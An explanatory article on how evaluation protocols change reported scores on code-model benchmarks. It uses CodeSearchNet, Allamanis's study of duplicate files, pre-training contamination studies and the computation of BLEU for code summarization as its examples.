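# Why scores on the same code benchmark differ between papers: preprocessing, duplicate removal and data splits

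## What a benchmark score depends on besides the model

A model of code is a machine-learning model, now almost always a neural network, that reads program text, writes it, or does both. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are shared datasets with known answers and a scoring rule. CodeSearchNet, one of the best known, tests whether a model can find the function that matches a plain-language description. A higher score means that the right function tends to appear nearer the top of the results.

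*CodeBERT* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model of that name and reported that it scored 0.7603 on CodeSearchNet. *GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) reported only 0.693 for CodeBERT on CodeSearchNet, although Feng and Guo worked on both papers. For the later paper, the team filtered the queries and had the models search a larger collection of functions, but kept the dataset's name. The new model, GraphCodeBERT, scored 0.713. That looks worse than CodeBERT's original 0.7603, although GraphCodeBERT beat CodeBERT when the team tested the two together.

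Besides the model, a benchmark score depends on the evaluation protocol, which consists of the dataset version, preprocessing, duplicate removal, data split, candidate pool or task list, and the code that computes the metric. Any of these can change while the benchmark's name stays the same.

### Tasks, data sets and metrics

Researchers have measured the effect of protocol choices mostly on a few tasks. In code completion, the model predicts the next token (a word-like unit such as a name or a bracket), statement or block from the code before it. In code summarization, it writes a short description of a function, and in the closely related task of method naming, it proposes the function's name. In code search, it ranks existing functions by how well they fit a query. In clone detection, it decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and in vulnerability detection, whether a piece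 of code contains a security flaw. Both are yes-or-no classifications. Issue fixing is the newest task and the closest to a programmer's job. The model receives a whole repository and a problem report, and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass.

For most of these tasks, researchers divide the data into three sets. They adjust the model's parameters on the training set and use the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They should not use the test set until the end, because it is meant to measure how the model performs on code that was not used to train it. Feng and colleagues, for instance, trained CodeBERT only on the training part of CodeSearchNet because they planned to test it on the rest. People who test today's large language models usually do not control the training data, and the code used for pre-training may already include test examples,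 a problem called contamination.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, so a model that classifies 94 of 100 functions correctly has an accuracy of 0.94. Accuracy can make a model look better than it is when one of the answers is rare. Suppose 10 of the 100 functions are vulnerable, and the model flags 8, of which 6 are vulnerable. Its precision, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, is 6/8, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of vulnerable functions that it flags, is 6/10, or 0.6. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6), or about 0.67. A model that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.

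Both CodeBERT scores are mean reciprocal ranks (MRR). MRR is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the position of the first correct result. If the correct function comes first for one query, second for another and third for a third, the MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or about 0.61.

### From repositories to a reported number

For *CodeSearchNet Challenge* (2019), Husain, Wu and colleagues collected code from public GitHub repositories. They left out forks, projects that no other project uses, and projects whose licence does not permit redistribution. From the rest they extracted about 6.5 million functions in six programming languages, some 2.3 million of them with documentation. A team that repeated the collection a year later would get different code. Benchmark makers also publish new releases under the same name. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked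 Indian Foundation Models* (2026), scores from different releases of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work at the command line, are not directly comparable.

The next factor is preprocessing, which covers every change to the data before training or testing, including filtering. Husain and colleagues kept only functions with documentation, because the documentation stands in for the search query. They then removed functions shorter than three lines, functions with "test" in their names, and pairs whose documentation had fewer than three tokens. Later users have added their own filters, and the filtered dataset usually keeps the original name. Husain and colleagues counted 503,502 documented Python functions. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes the Python part of CodeSearchNet as 251,820 training, 13,914 validation and 14,918 test examples, a little over half as many in total.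 These are the same counts as in the version Guo and colleagues filtered six years earlier.

Preprocessing also changes the examples that are kept. Husain and colleagues cut each piece of documentation to its first paragraph to make it more like a query, and for their own models they split identifiers, turning `camelCase` into "camel" and "case". Many teams truncate long inputs. *CodeSSM* (2025) uses a limit of 512 tokens for several tasks but 400 for Devign, a vulnerability detection benchmark. Any flaw beyond the limit is missing from the model's input. It is debatable whether such choices are part of the model or part of the test, but two papers that make them differently have run different experiments.

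Deduplication means removing all but one copy of each group of duplicates. The same function can turn up in many repositories because programmers copy code freely and many tools generate it. Some copies are exact. Others are near-duplicates, which match except for small edits, and finding them requires choosing a similarity threshold. Husain and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the whole dataset. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization*, removed only validation and test examples that also occur in the training set. These cross-set duplicates let a model score by recalling what it has already seen. Two papers can therefore both describe their data as "deduplicated" and mean different things. In the survey by Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility*, 67.1 percent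 of benchmark makers skipped deduplication or did not report it.

Then the team splits the data. Husain and colleagues report splitting *CodeSearchNet* into 80 percent for training and 10 percent each for validation and testing. The files on its Hugging Face page, where many researchers now get the dataset, contain 1,880,853 training, 89,154 validation and 100,529 test examples, or about 91, 4 and 5 percent. The proportions matter less than what the split keeps apart, and there are three common designs.

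A random split shuffles all the examples and then divides them. Functions from one project can end up in both the training and test data, so researchers also call this a mixed-project split. Nie and colleagues match each kind of split to a situation a developer might face. Their example for this one is a programmer who has commented some of her functions and wants a model to comment the others. The split tests whether a model trained on part of a project can help with the rest.

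A cross-project split keeps each project whole, so no project appears in both training and test data. It matches the situation of a programmer whose project has no comments yet and who must use a model trained on other people's code. Project-specific names and habits help the model much less under this split.

With a time-based split, also called time-segmented or chronological, the model trains on older code and is tested on newer code. This matches real use, where a programmer installs a model and then uses it on code she writes over the following months. Under the other two designs, a model may learn from code written after the test example. The choice of split can change which of two models scores higher, as Nie and colleagues found for code summarization.

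Readers cannot always tell which split design a paper used. According to GitHub's description of CodeSearchNet (copied on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software), code from one repository appears in only one partition, which makes the split cross-project. Husain and colleagues do not mention this rule in their paper on the dataset, and Nie and colleagues list CodeBERT's comment-generation experiments, which use the same dataset, as mixed-project.

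For search, the score also depends on the candidate pool, the set of functions among which the model must find the correct one. Husain and colleagues gave each query 999 wrong answers, or distractors, alongside the correct one. When a model rates each function separately, adding candidates can lower the correct function's rank but never raise it, so the same model's MRR stays the same or falls as the pool grows.

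Scores reported under the name CodeSearchNet can also come from different tests. Husain and colleagues ran a second test with 99 real search queries, about 4,000 relevance ratings by programmers and a different metric. Their best model on the 999-distractor test used self-attention, the mechanism behind today's large language models. But on the 99 queries, the best of their baselines was the simplest, a neural bag of words, which ignores word order. So from the start, the best model on CodeSearchNet depended on which test was used. *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of code benchmarks, later added another test set, CodeSearchNet AdvTest.

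Benchmarks for issue fixing and other agent work use a task list instead of a candidate pool. Teams may run the full list, a subset or a corrected version. They also choose an agent harness, the software that gives the model its tools, prompts and retries, and a better harness can raise the same model's score.

Finally, a score depends on the metric code, which is easy to overlook because the metric's name looks definite. Husain and colleagues report an average MRR of 0.6167 for their bag-of-words model. Feng and colleagues copied that model's six per-language scores exactly but report an average of 0.5181. They explain that they took the plain mean of the six languages, whereas the original figure comes from searching candidates in all six languages at once. The original table supports this, because its average for the self-attention model, 0.7011, is higher than each of the six language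 scores and so cannot be an average of them. *Bridging Pre-trained Models and Downstream Tasks for Source Code Understanding* (2021) gives a third published value for CodeBERT, 0.676 on the "CodeSearchNet corpus", which equals the figure that Guo and colleagues report for Java alone. For summaries, the usual metric is BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text and exists in several versions.

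The scoring rule can change how a benchmark ranks the same agents. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares eight agent submissions that appear on both GSO and SWE-fficiency, two leaderboards for making code faster. The leaderboards disagree about which submission is better in 9 of the 28 possible pairs. The researchers then rescored the same SWE-fficiency outputs with a rule like GSO's, which counts how many tasks reach the level of a reference solution. The disagreements fell to 6, and the rank correlation between the leaderboards, which is 1 when the orders are identical, rose from 0.452 to 0.762. Applying SWE-fficiency's rule to the GSO outputs made the agreement worse. Eight submissions is a small sample.

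### Repeating a result and comparing two results

Checking a published score is a separate task from comparing it with another paper's score, and the terms for checking have been used inconsistently. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies that each gathered their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results somebody has confirmed, used the two words the other way round until 2020. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) calls a result "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the original team's code and data, and "replicated" when the different team develops its own. Older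 badges keep the old meaning. For benchmark scores, reproducing means getting the same score again with the same data and code, and replicating means getting it again with new data or new code.

*Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, 2023) defines an experiment as reproducible if independent investigators draw the same conclusion from it, even when the outputs differ. By that standard, CodeBERT's lead over RoBERTa, a model pre-trained on ordinary text, held up well. CodeBERT scored 0.7603 to RoBERTa's 0.697 in the first paper and 0.693 to 0.617 in the second, where both models scored lower.

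Benchmark scores can be hard to reproduce. Gundersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 16 identical training runs of one network gave test accuracies between 9 and 99 percent. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 studies that used OpenAI's models and came with code and data. Only five were complete enough to run, and they could not fully reproduce any of those five.

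Even perfectly reproducible scores may not show which model is better. Someone with the right files might reproduce both 0.7603 and 0.693, but those two scores belong to the same model. For a comparison, Gundersen and colleagues require that the competing models learn from the same experience and are tested on the same task with the same measure. A paper has internal comparability when all its scores come from one evaluation protocol. Scores from different papers have cross-paper comparability when their protocols are similar enough for the difference to be credited to the models. How similar they must be depends on the size of that difference, so a gap of 0.02 needs a much closer match than a gap of 0.3.

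Scores in the same table may not be comparable if some were copied from other papers, because those papers may have used different protocols. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models and found that 8 reran the competing models under one setup, while 22 took some or all comparison scores from other reports. Language models classified the reports and no human has checked the results, but the two main models agreed well on these items.

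Differences across papers appear to be worse, though the evidence is limited. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 published results on a wide range of AI benchmarks. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was nothing to check it against. In 181 cases they could compare scores from several organizations for the same model, benchmark and metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than their 5 percent threshold. Some of these differences will be due to chance, because the threshold ignores sampling noise. Surveys that tabulate other people's results face the same problem. The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) compares techniques only where they run on the same underlying model, looks for trends that hold on several benchmarks, and describes its findings as suggestive.

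## Ten code corpora: copies shared by training and test files

In 2017 Lopes and colleagues reported huge numbers of near-copies among the code files on GitHub, but researchers who trained models on such code largely ignored them. In *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, Allamanis (2018) counted the copies in ten datasets used to train such models and measured how much they raised the scores of several models.

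### Where the copies fall

The effect of duplicate files depends on whether the copies are in the training set, the test set or both. In-train duplicates, which are all in the training set, give the repeated content extra weight during training. In-test duplicates, which are all in the test set, make one right or wrong answer count several times, which can raise or lower the score. Cross-set duplicates, which have copies in both sets, almost always raise it.

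Allamanis puts the double counting into a formula. Suppose a dataset D has |D| files, of which |X| are distinct, and the distinct file xᵢ appears cᵢ times. The duplication factor d is the share of files that would disappear if one kept a single copy of each:

d = (|D| − |X|) / |D|

Let f(xᵢ) be the score on one file, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The ordinary average over all files, f̂, then splits into two parts:

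f̂ = (1 − d) · f̄ + d · β

f̄ is the average with each distinct file counted once, which is usually the number a researcher wants. β is the average over only the extra copies, so a file that appears three times is counted twice in β.

In an invented dataset of five files, file A appears three times and files B and C once each. Two of the five files are extra copies, so d is 0.4. If a model scores 0.9 on A, 0.5 on B and 0.4 on C, then f̄ is 0.6 and β is 0.9. The reported average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.72. The copies raise the average from 0.6 to 0.72 only because the model scores well on the repeated file.

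The same formula applies to the training loss, the quantity that a model minimizes while it learns, but it does not account for memorization. A cross-set duplicate raises f(xᵢ) itself, and measuring the increase requires training and testing models.

### Finding near-duplicates

The ten datasets' creators had all already tried to remove exact copies, which left near-duplicates. Allamanis adapted SourcererCC, an existing tool for detecting copied code, to find them.

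The detector splits each file into tokens and keeps only the identifiers (names of variables, functions and so on) and the literals (numbers and strings). It stores these both as a set, which lists each one once, and as a multiset, which also records how often each occurs. It then compares two files by Jaccard similarity, the size of what they share divided by the size of everything that either contains. It treats the files as duplicates if the similarity is above 0.8 for the sets and above 0.7 for the multisets.

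If two files have 30 distinct names and literals each and share 27 of them, their similarity is 27/33, or 0.82, and they pass the first test. If they share only 26, it is 26/34, or 0.76, and the detector treats the files as different. Allamanis reports that changing the thresholds has little effect on the results. He skipped files with fewer than 20 identifier tokens, since short files can look alike by accident. He also grouped files that were linked through a shared match, so if A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one group.

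To check the tool, he read 200 flagged pairs, half from a JavaScript dataset and half from a Java one, and every pair was a real duplicate. This shows that false alarms are rare, but it does not measure how many copies the tool missed. If a programmer copies a file and renames most of its variables, both fingerprints change and the tool will probably miss the copy. The rates below are therefore best read as rates of fairly obvious copying.

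### How much the ten datasets repeat

The last column of the table gives the expected share of test files that have a copy in the training set when the files are split at random, 60 percent for training and 40 percent for testing.

| Dataset | Files (thousands) | Duplication factor d | Test files with a copy in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| C#-19 | 28.3 | 10.6% | 11.7% |
| Concode (Java) | 229.3 | 68.7% | 77.8% |
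| Java GitHub Corpus | 1,853.7 | 24.8% | 29.6% |
| Java-Small | 79.8 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Java-Large | 1,863.4 | 20.2% | 24.1% |
| JavaScript-150k | 112.0 | 20.7% | 24.1% |
| Python-150k | 126.0 | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| Python docstrings v1 | 105.2 | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| Python docstrings v2 | 194.6 | 31.5% | 37.4% |
| Python Autocomplete | 70.4 | 20.3% | 24.5% |

The last column is higher than the duplication factor d in every row, although the paper's text describes it as lower. The columns differ because d leaves out one file from each group of copies, whereas the last column counts every test file with a copy in training.

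Concode has the most duplication of the ten corpora. Each example is a single Java method, and short methods repeat more often than whole files. The Python docstring datasets also consist of single functions. Duplication in their two versions differs by a factor of more than three, so two papers that both write "Python docstrings" may have tested on very different amounts of repeated code. Smaller datasets from a few hand-picked projects, such as Java-Small, contain less duplication.

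In Java-Large, 24.1 percent of test files have a copy in the training set under a random split, compared with 8.9 percent under the dataset's own cross-project split. The cross-project split puts all of a project's files in the same set, so copies made within a project, such as old versions and generated files, stay together. Files shared by several projects can still appear in both the training and test sets.

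### Scores with and without the shared copies

For the experiments, Allamanis shuffled the files and used half for training, a tenth for validation and the rest for testing. He kept the duplicates in the training data, as earlier papers had done, and tested each trained model twice: on test files that have no copies anywhere, and on a test set that still contains the cross-set duplicates. Since the model is the same both times, the difference cannot come from its training. (For the documentation task, he rescored the output that the original researchers supplied.)

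| Task and model | Measure | Without cross-set duplicates | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method naming, code2vec | F1 | 44.71 | 50.98 |
| Variable naming, JsNice | Accuracy | 34.44 | 55.04 |
| Completion, simple neural language model | Accuracy, all tokens | 49.1 | 55.1 |
| Completion, simple neural language model | Accuracy, identifiers | 8.6 | 17.7 |
| Completion, PHOG | Accuracy, identifiers | 48.94 | 61.43 |
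| Completion, PHOG | Accuracy, string literals | 25.62 | 43.89 |
| Writing documentation, sequence-to-sequence model | BLEU | 12.32 | 13.86 |

Every score is higher with the duplicates, but the size of the increase varies widely. The language model's accuracy on all tokens rises by 6 points, or about an eighth, while its accuracy on identifiers doubles. Most tokens in a program are brackets, keywords and others that a model can predict from the grammar. String literals and names that one programmer invented are nearly impossible to guess unless the model has seen the file.

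A reader cannot tell from the overlap rate alone how much to subtract from a published score. Java-Large and JavaScript-150k have the same expected overlap, 24.1 percent, but code2vec gains about 6 points of F1 from the copies in Java-Large, while JsNice gains more than 20 points of accuracy from those in JavaScript-150k.

Removing the duplicates from the training data as well made a smaller difference. Code2vec improved slightly, from 44.71 to 46.04, and most of the other results stayed close or improved. Allamanis suggests that models waste some of their capacity on learning the repeated files. JsNice fell to 29.41, perhaps because it had less data to learn from and he had left its settings at their defaults.

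### Why larger models gain more

Duplicates can change the ranking of models as well as their scores, because they raise some models' scores more than others. Allamanis varied the size of the simple language model by changing the length of its token vectors. The gap between its scores with and without duplicates widened as the model grew, since a larger model can store more of the files it has seen.

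An invented example shows how overlap between training and test files can reverse a ranking. Model A gets 45 percent of predictions right on unseen files and 70 percent on files seen in training. With an overlap of 24.1 percent, its score is 0.759 × 45 + 0.241 × 70, or 51.0 percent. With an overlap of 8.9 percent, it is 0.911 × 45 + 0.089 × 70, or 47.2 percent. Model B is better on unseen files but memorizes less of its training data.

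| | Unseen files | Seen files | Score at 24.1% overlap | Score at 8.9% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45% | 70% | 51.0% | 47.2% |
| Model B | 47% | 58% | 49.7% | 48.0% |

Model A scores higher than Model B under the random split but lower under the project split. A paper that used only the random split would recommend the wrong model for new code, even though it tested both models in the same way. In practice, part of the gap between two splits comes from project-specific names and habits rather than copies.

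Allamanis did not find a published ranking that reverses in this way. In the one ordering he comments on, PHOG stayed well ahead of the simple language model after he removed the duplicates. His evidence shows that rankings can change, but not how often they did.

### When copies belong in the test

Whether duplicates are a flaw depends on how the tool will be used. A programmer who wants a copy of an existing file pastes it instead of typing it with a completion tool. Such a tool will therefore rarely be used to write files that are already in its training set, so test files with training copies misrepresent how it will be used.

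A fair test of JsNice as people used it, however, would contain some duplicates. The tool restores readable variable names in JavaScript stripped of them. Its developers told Allamanis that users of the online service often submit code with popular libraries bundled in, in many versions. Recognizing a known library is therefore part of the task, and a test without duplicates would be too hard. Allamanis agreed, and his figure of 34.44 applies only to new code.

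The effect of duplicates depends on the task as well as the user. In C#-19, 10.6 percent of the files are surplus copies, but most of these copies are generated files with few variables. In one task built on that dataset, a model predicts which variable belongs at a given place in the code. Only 0.5 percent of that task's test points are duplicates, so Allamanis left the task out of his experiments.

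Deleting files is not the only remedy. Near-duplicates differ slightly, and a model may learn something from the differences. Allamanis therefore offers an alternative, which keeps every file but gives each one a weight of 1/cᵢ:

f̄ = (1/|X|) · Σ f(xᵢ)/cᵢ, summed over all files in D

In the five-file example, each copy of A now counts for a third, and the average comes out at 0.6 again. Weighting corrects the double counting but does not stop a model from remembering a test file whose copy is in the training set, so researchers who use weights still have to keep each group of copies on one side of the split. A time-based split needs the same care, because a programmer can paste an old file into a new one after the cut-off date.

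### Copies between the pre-training data and the test set

The models in these experiments were trained on one dataset. From 2020 on, many researchers instead pre-trained a model on a large collection of code, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a smaller dataset for one task. Even if the smaller dataset has no duplicates, the larger collection may still contain copies of its test files.

*On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looked for such overlap with the detector and thresholds that Allamanis had used. It compared the Java and Python functions in CodeSearchNet, the pre-training dataset for CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5, with five datasets for later tasks. In CodeTrans, a set of Java methods with C# translations, 22.8 percent of the examples had copies in CodeSearchNet. The figure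 was 15.0 percent for Python-150 and 13.8 percent for TL-CodeSum, a Java summarization dataset. It was below 5 percent for FunCom, also used for summarization, and for BigCloneBench, a clone detection benchmark. Python-150 comes from the Python docstring collection and is not the Python-150k in the table above.

To measure the effect, the team pre-trained pairs of models from scratch. The first model in each pair was trained on 100,000 CodeSearchNet functions plus the 29,000 that overlap with the later datasets. The second was trained on the same 100,000 plus 29,000 functions that do not overlap, with the same overall mix of languages. The team then fine-tuned both on the same task, after removing duplicates within the task's own data, and tested them only on the test examples that were in the first model's pre-training data.

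They also varied the fine-tuning method. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters. LoRA keeps them fixed and trains small additional matrices, and prefix tuning trains only extra vectors that steer the model. Each cell below gives the score of the model that had seen the test examples, then the score of the model that had not.

| Task | Measure | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
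|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, CodeTrans | BLEU | 87.56 / 87.41 | 83.21 / 82.25 | 70.02 / 58.77 |
| Summarization, Python-150 | BLEU | 19.23 / 19.06 | 17.84 / 16.98 | 17.21 / 16.02 |
| Summarization, TL-CodeSum | BLEU | 18.80 / 17.55 | 14.61 / 13.86 | 14.10 / 13.15 |
| Search, Python-150 | MRR × 100 | 79.04 / 78.31 | 77.84 / 76.62 | 75.07 / 73.86 |

The model trained on the test examples before fine-tuning scores higher in all twelve comparisons. The difference is statistically significant every time with LoRA and prefix tuning, but only for TL-CodeSum and code search with full fine-tuning. The likely reason is that full fine-tuning overwrites some of what the model memorized, while LoRA and prefix tuning preserve it. The advantage also grew as the team froze more layers, which prevents fine-tuning from changing them.

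Most of these gains are small, and they apply only to the overlapping part of the test set. If the rest of the test set is unaffected, a gain of 0.73 on about 15 percent of the Python-150 examples adds only 0.1 to the whole score. The exception is the prefix-tuning result on CodeTrans, which would add about 2.5 points.

Overlap can also distort a comparison between training methods. On CodeTrans, prefix tuning trails full fine-tuning by 17.5 points when the models have seen the test examples and by 28.6 points when they have not, so testing on leaked examples would understate the gap on new code.

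Hernández López and colleagues could not repeat the original pre-training of CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, so they looked for signs that the models had memorized the overlapping examples. In their own experiment, they compared a model that had seen these examples with one that had not. As they froze more layers, the first model's performance fell less on the overlapping examples than on the others, while the second model's fell about equally on both. All three public models also show a smaller drop on the overlapping examples, with UniXcoder showing the strongest pattern and CodeBERT the weakest. This is indirect evidence that the overlap affects their scores, but it does not measure the effect in points.

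Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, tested whether such overlap always inflates scores. They pre-trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on CodeSearchNet functions mixed with test examples from later tasks. Even when they included each question together with its answer, the planted examples did not improve scores after 50 passes of fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples. Without fine-tuning, the planted examples helped GPT-2 much more. They raised its score for translating Java to C# from 10.00 to 41.48 on CodeBLEU, which measures similarity to the reference code. With only 500 fine-tuning examples, the advantage lasted for the first few passes and then faded.

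On TL-CodeSum, Hernández López and colleagues found a significant gain after full fine-tuning, but Yang and colleagues did not. The difference may come from pre-training. The model in the Hernández López study had been pre-trained to write documentation for code, which is almost the same task as summarization, while RoBERTa in the Yang study had only been pre-trained to fill in missing tokens. The BLEU scores in the two papers, about 19 and about 39, are not comparable because Hernández López and colleagues removed internal duplicates and scored only the overlapping examples.

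People often use large language models without fine-tuning them for one task, and in that case the advantage does not fade. Yang and colleagues could not retrain such models, so they took functions from the published pre-training data of LLaMA and StarCoder, 100 for each task, and made altered versions by changing the names in the code. Both models did better on the originals, by 6 to 22 percent for generating code and by 7 to 18 percent for summarizing it. The gain appeared only if the question and its answer were together in the pre-training data. If the data contained only one of the two, or both in separate places, the team found no significant inflation. They had changed names in those tests too, so the renaming is unlikely to explain the gain.

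### Overlap with the training data of current code models

Researchers can measure this overlap only when a model's makers publish their training data, and the makers of most leading models do not. Much of the evidence therefore comes from StarCoder, an open model released in 2023. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 benchmarks with the Python, Java and C/C++ files in StarCoder's pre-training data. A fast program flagged thousands of pairs with similar text, and eight annotators checked them and found that fewer than a third were real duplicates.

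On average, 4.8 percent of the examples in a Python benchmark had a copy in the training data, against 2.8 percent for Java and 0.7 percent for C/C++. Rates varied widely between benchmarks. QuixBugs, a small set of programs with known bugs, was in the training data in full because somebody had put a copy on GitHub, and it accounts for more than half of the Python average. The rate for SWE-bench Verified, an issue-fixing benchmark, was 10.6 percent, or 53 of 500 tasks. For BigCloneBench it was 55.7 percent, and almost all of the overlap came from one copy of the Elasticsearch search engine. BigCloneBench's overlap with CodeSearchNet had been below 5 percent, so a benchmark's leakage rate depends on the training data it is compared with.

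Zhou and colleagues also tested StarCoder on APPS, a set of programming problems, and report that its 7-billion-parameter version solved 4.4 percent of the leaked problems and 0.9 percent of the others at the first attempt. The ratio is uncertain because they found only 108 leaked problems in APPS, and 4.4 percent of those is fewer than five. Problems that people copy to many websites may also be easier than the rest.

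The rates depend even more on what counts as a copy. Zhou and colleagues found 1.8 percent of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, in StarCoder's data, which comes from a code collection called The Stack. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier search for programs similar in text or structure to the benchmark's reference solutions. That search found 18.9 percent of HumanEval in The Stack and 12.2 percent in The Pile, a more general text collection, according to the summary in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024). Models also did much better on tasks for which they had seen a similar solution, whatever the task's difficulty or length.

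Leakage estimates vary even more for MBPP, a set of 974 basic Python problems. Zhou and colleagues put its leakage at 0.4 percent. *MHPP* (2024) reports that another leak detector flagged 65.4 percent of MBPP's test set, and notes that the people who wrote the problems were allowed to consult websites. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, put the leakage at 100 percent. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a recent open model, including all of the data used after pre-training and a 1 percent sample of the pre-training data. They were looking for what they call semantic duplicates, training examples that teach a model enough to solve a test problem even if the wording and code are different. They also found such duplicates for 76 percent of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site.

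The 100 percent figure may be too high. MBPP includes tasks such as flattening a nested list, which thousands of tutorials explain, so a match may show only that the task is common. The team also used a language model to check each problem against hundreds of candidates, and one false match is enough to mark a problem as leaked. A stronger model rechecked the matches to reduce this risk.

Their fine-tuning experiments provide stronger evidence. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MBPP, training on exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the problems the model had seen. Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 7 points on the other half. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, so the models had apparently learned the benchmark's style. Deleting leaked problems from a test set may therefore not remove all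 of the advantage.

The usual filters also miss most of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues reran the cleaning procedures that several model makers have published, and each removed at most 6.5 percent of the duplicates they had found. Di, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *TRACER*, labelled 540 pairs of benchmark tasks and training tasks by hand and ran three existing detectors on them. The detectors missed between 42 and 83 percent of the related pairs. Their own system, which uses a language model to compare the tasks, missed 9 percent. It also leaves out trivial tasks, such as adding up a list, because finding those in the training data is weak evidence of leakage. They count two tasks as related even if the tasks share only an algorithm, and the older detectors would do better under a stricter definition.

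New benchmarks face the same uncertainty. *PolyCodeEval* (October 2026) takes its tasks from public repositories that the tested models may have seen. It uses newly written task descriptions and prevents access to the solutions during the test, but still warns that its scores are not free of contamination.

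## Code summarization: preprocessing and versions of the BLEU metric

Researchers usually score code summaries with BLEU, which rates their similarity to programmers' own comments from 0 to 100. A model called Deepcom had a reported score of 38.17 in 2018, and another called Astattgru had a reported score of 19.61 in 2019. Google's guide to BLEU scores for translation describes 30 to 40 as "understandable to good translations" and 10 to 19 as "hard to get the gist". In *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021), Ensheng Shi, Wang and colleagues trained both models on the same data and scored them with six versions of BLEU that earlier papers had used. Astattgru scored higher than Deepcom on all six.

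The team tested five models. CodeNN, the oldest, is a recurrent neural network that reads a method's tokens. Deepcom reads the method's syntax tree, flattened into a sequence, and Astattgru reads both the tokens and the tree. NCS, which Ahmad, Ray and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Transformer-based Approach for Source Code Summarization*, is a Transformer that can copy words from the code. Rencos looks up the most similar methods in the training set and uses them while writing the summary.

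### Three datasets of Java methods

*Summarizing Source Code with Transferred API Knowledge* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced TL-CodeSum, a dataset of 87,136 Java methods from 9,732 GitHub projects created in 2015 and 2016 that had at least 20 stars. Each method's summary is the first sentence of the comment above it. The split is random, with 69,708 methods for training and 8,714 each for validation and testing, and exact duplicates were not removed.

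LeClair and colleagues built Funcom (2019) from 51 million methods. They kept those with English comments and removed generated code and exact copies, leaving 2.1 million methods from about 29,000 projects. Their split is cross-project, with 90 percent of the data for training. Funcom also has a later version, which *Code to Comment "Translation"* (Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues, 2020) reports has about 800 fewer examples and a reshuffled split.

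The third dataset is the Java part of CodeSearchNet, with 496,688 methods. Ensheng Shi and colleagues dropped 448 that their parser could not read.

TL-CodeSum, the smallest dataset, gave by far the highest scores. The five models averaged 30.35 on it, 14.17 on Funcom and 4.72 on CodeSearchNet. The best model was Rencos on TL-CodeSum (42.46, against 39.50 for NCS) and NCS on Funcom (18.07, against 15.47 for Rencos). Size alone would favour the larger datasets, since the score of NCS rose from 14.70 to 29.03 when the team kept one Funcom test set fixed and raised the training data from 69,708 to 1.9 million methods. Much of TL-CodeSum's advantage must therefore come from its duplicates and its random split (the next section covers the team's experiment on splits).

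### How BLEU works

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 for machine translation. In code summarization, it compares the model's summary with a reference text, the programmer's comment. It uses the n-gram precision pₙ, which is the share of the summary's n-grams (sequences of n words) that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can count for only one match, so repeating a common word does not raise the precision.

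BLEU usually combines the precisions for one to four words as a geometric mean:

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, stops a model from scoring well by producing only two or three words that are likely to match the reference. It is 1 if the summary is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the summary. Papers usually multiply the BLEU score by 100.

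Suppose the programmer wrote "returns the name of the current user" and the model writes "returns the current user name". All five of the model's words occur in the reference, so p₁ is 1. Three of its four word pairs match, so p₂ is 0.75. One of its three three-word sequences, "the current user", matches, so p₃ is 0.33. Neither of its four-word sequences matches, so p₄ is 0. The product is therefore 0, and a good summary gets the same score as random words.

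Smoothing methods avoid this by replacing the zero with a small positive value. A common method adds 1 to both the number of matches and the total for sequences of two or more words. In the example, p₂ becomes 4/5, p₃ becomes 2/4 and p₄ becomes 1/3. The geometric mean is 0.60, the brevity penalty for five words against seven is 0.67, and the score is 40.5.

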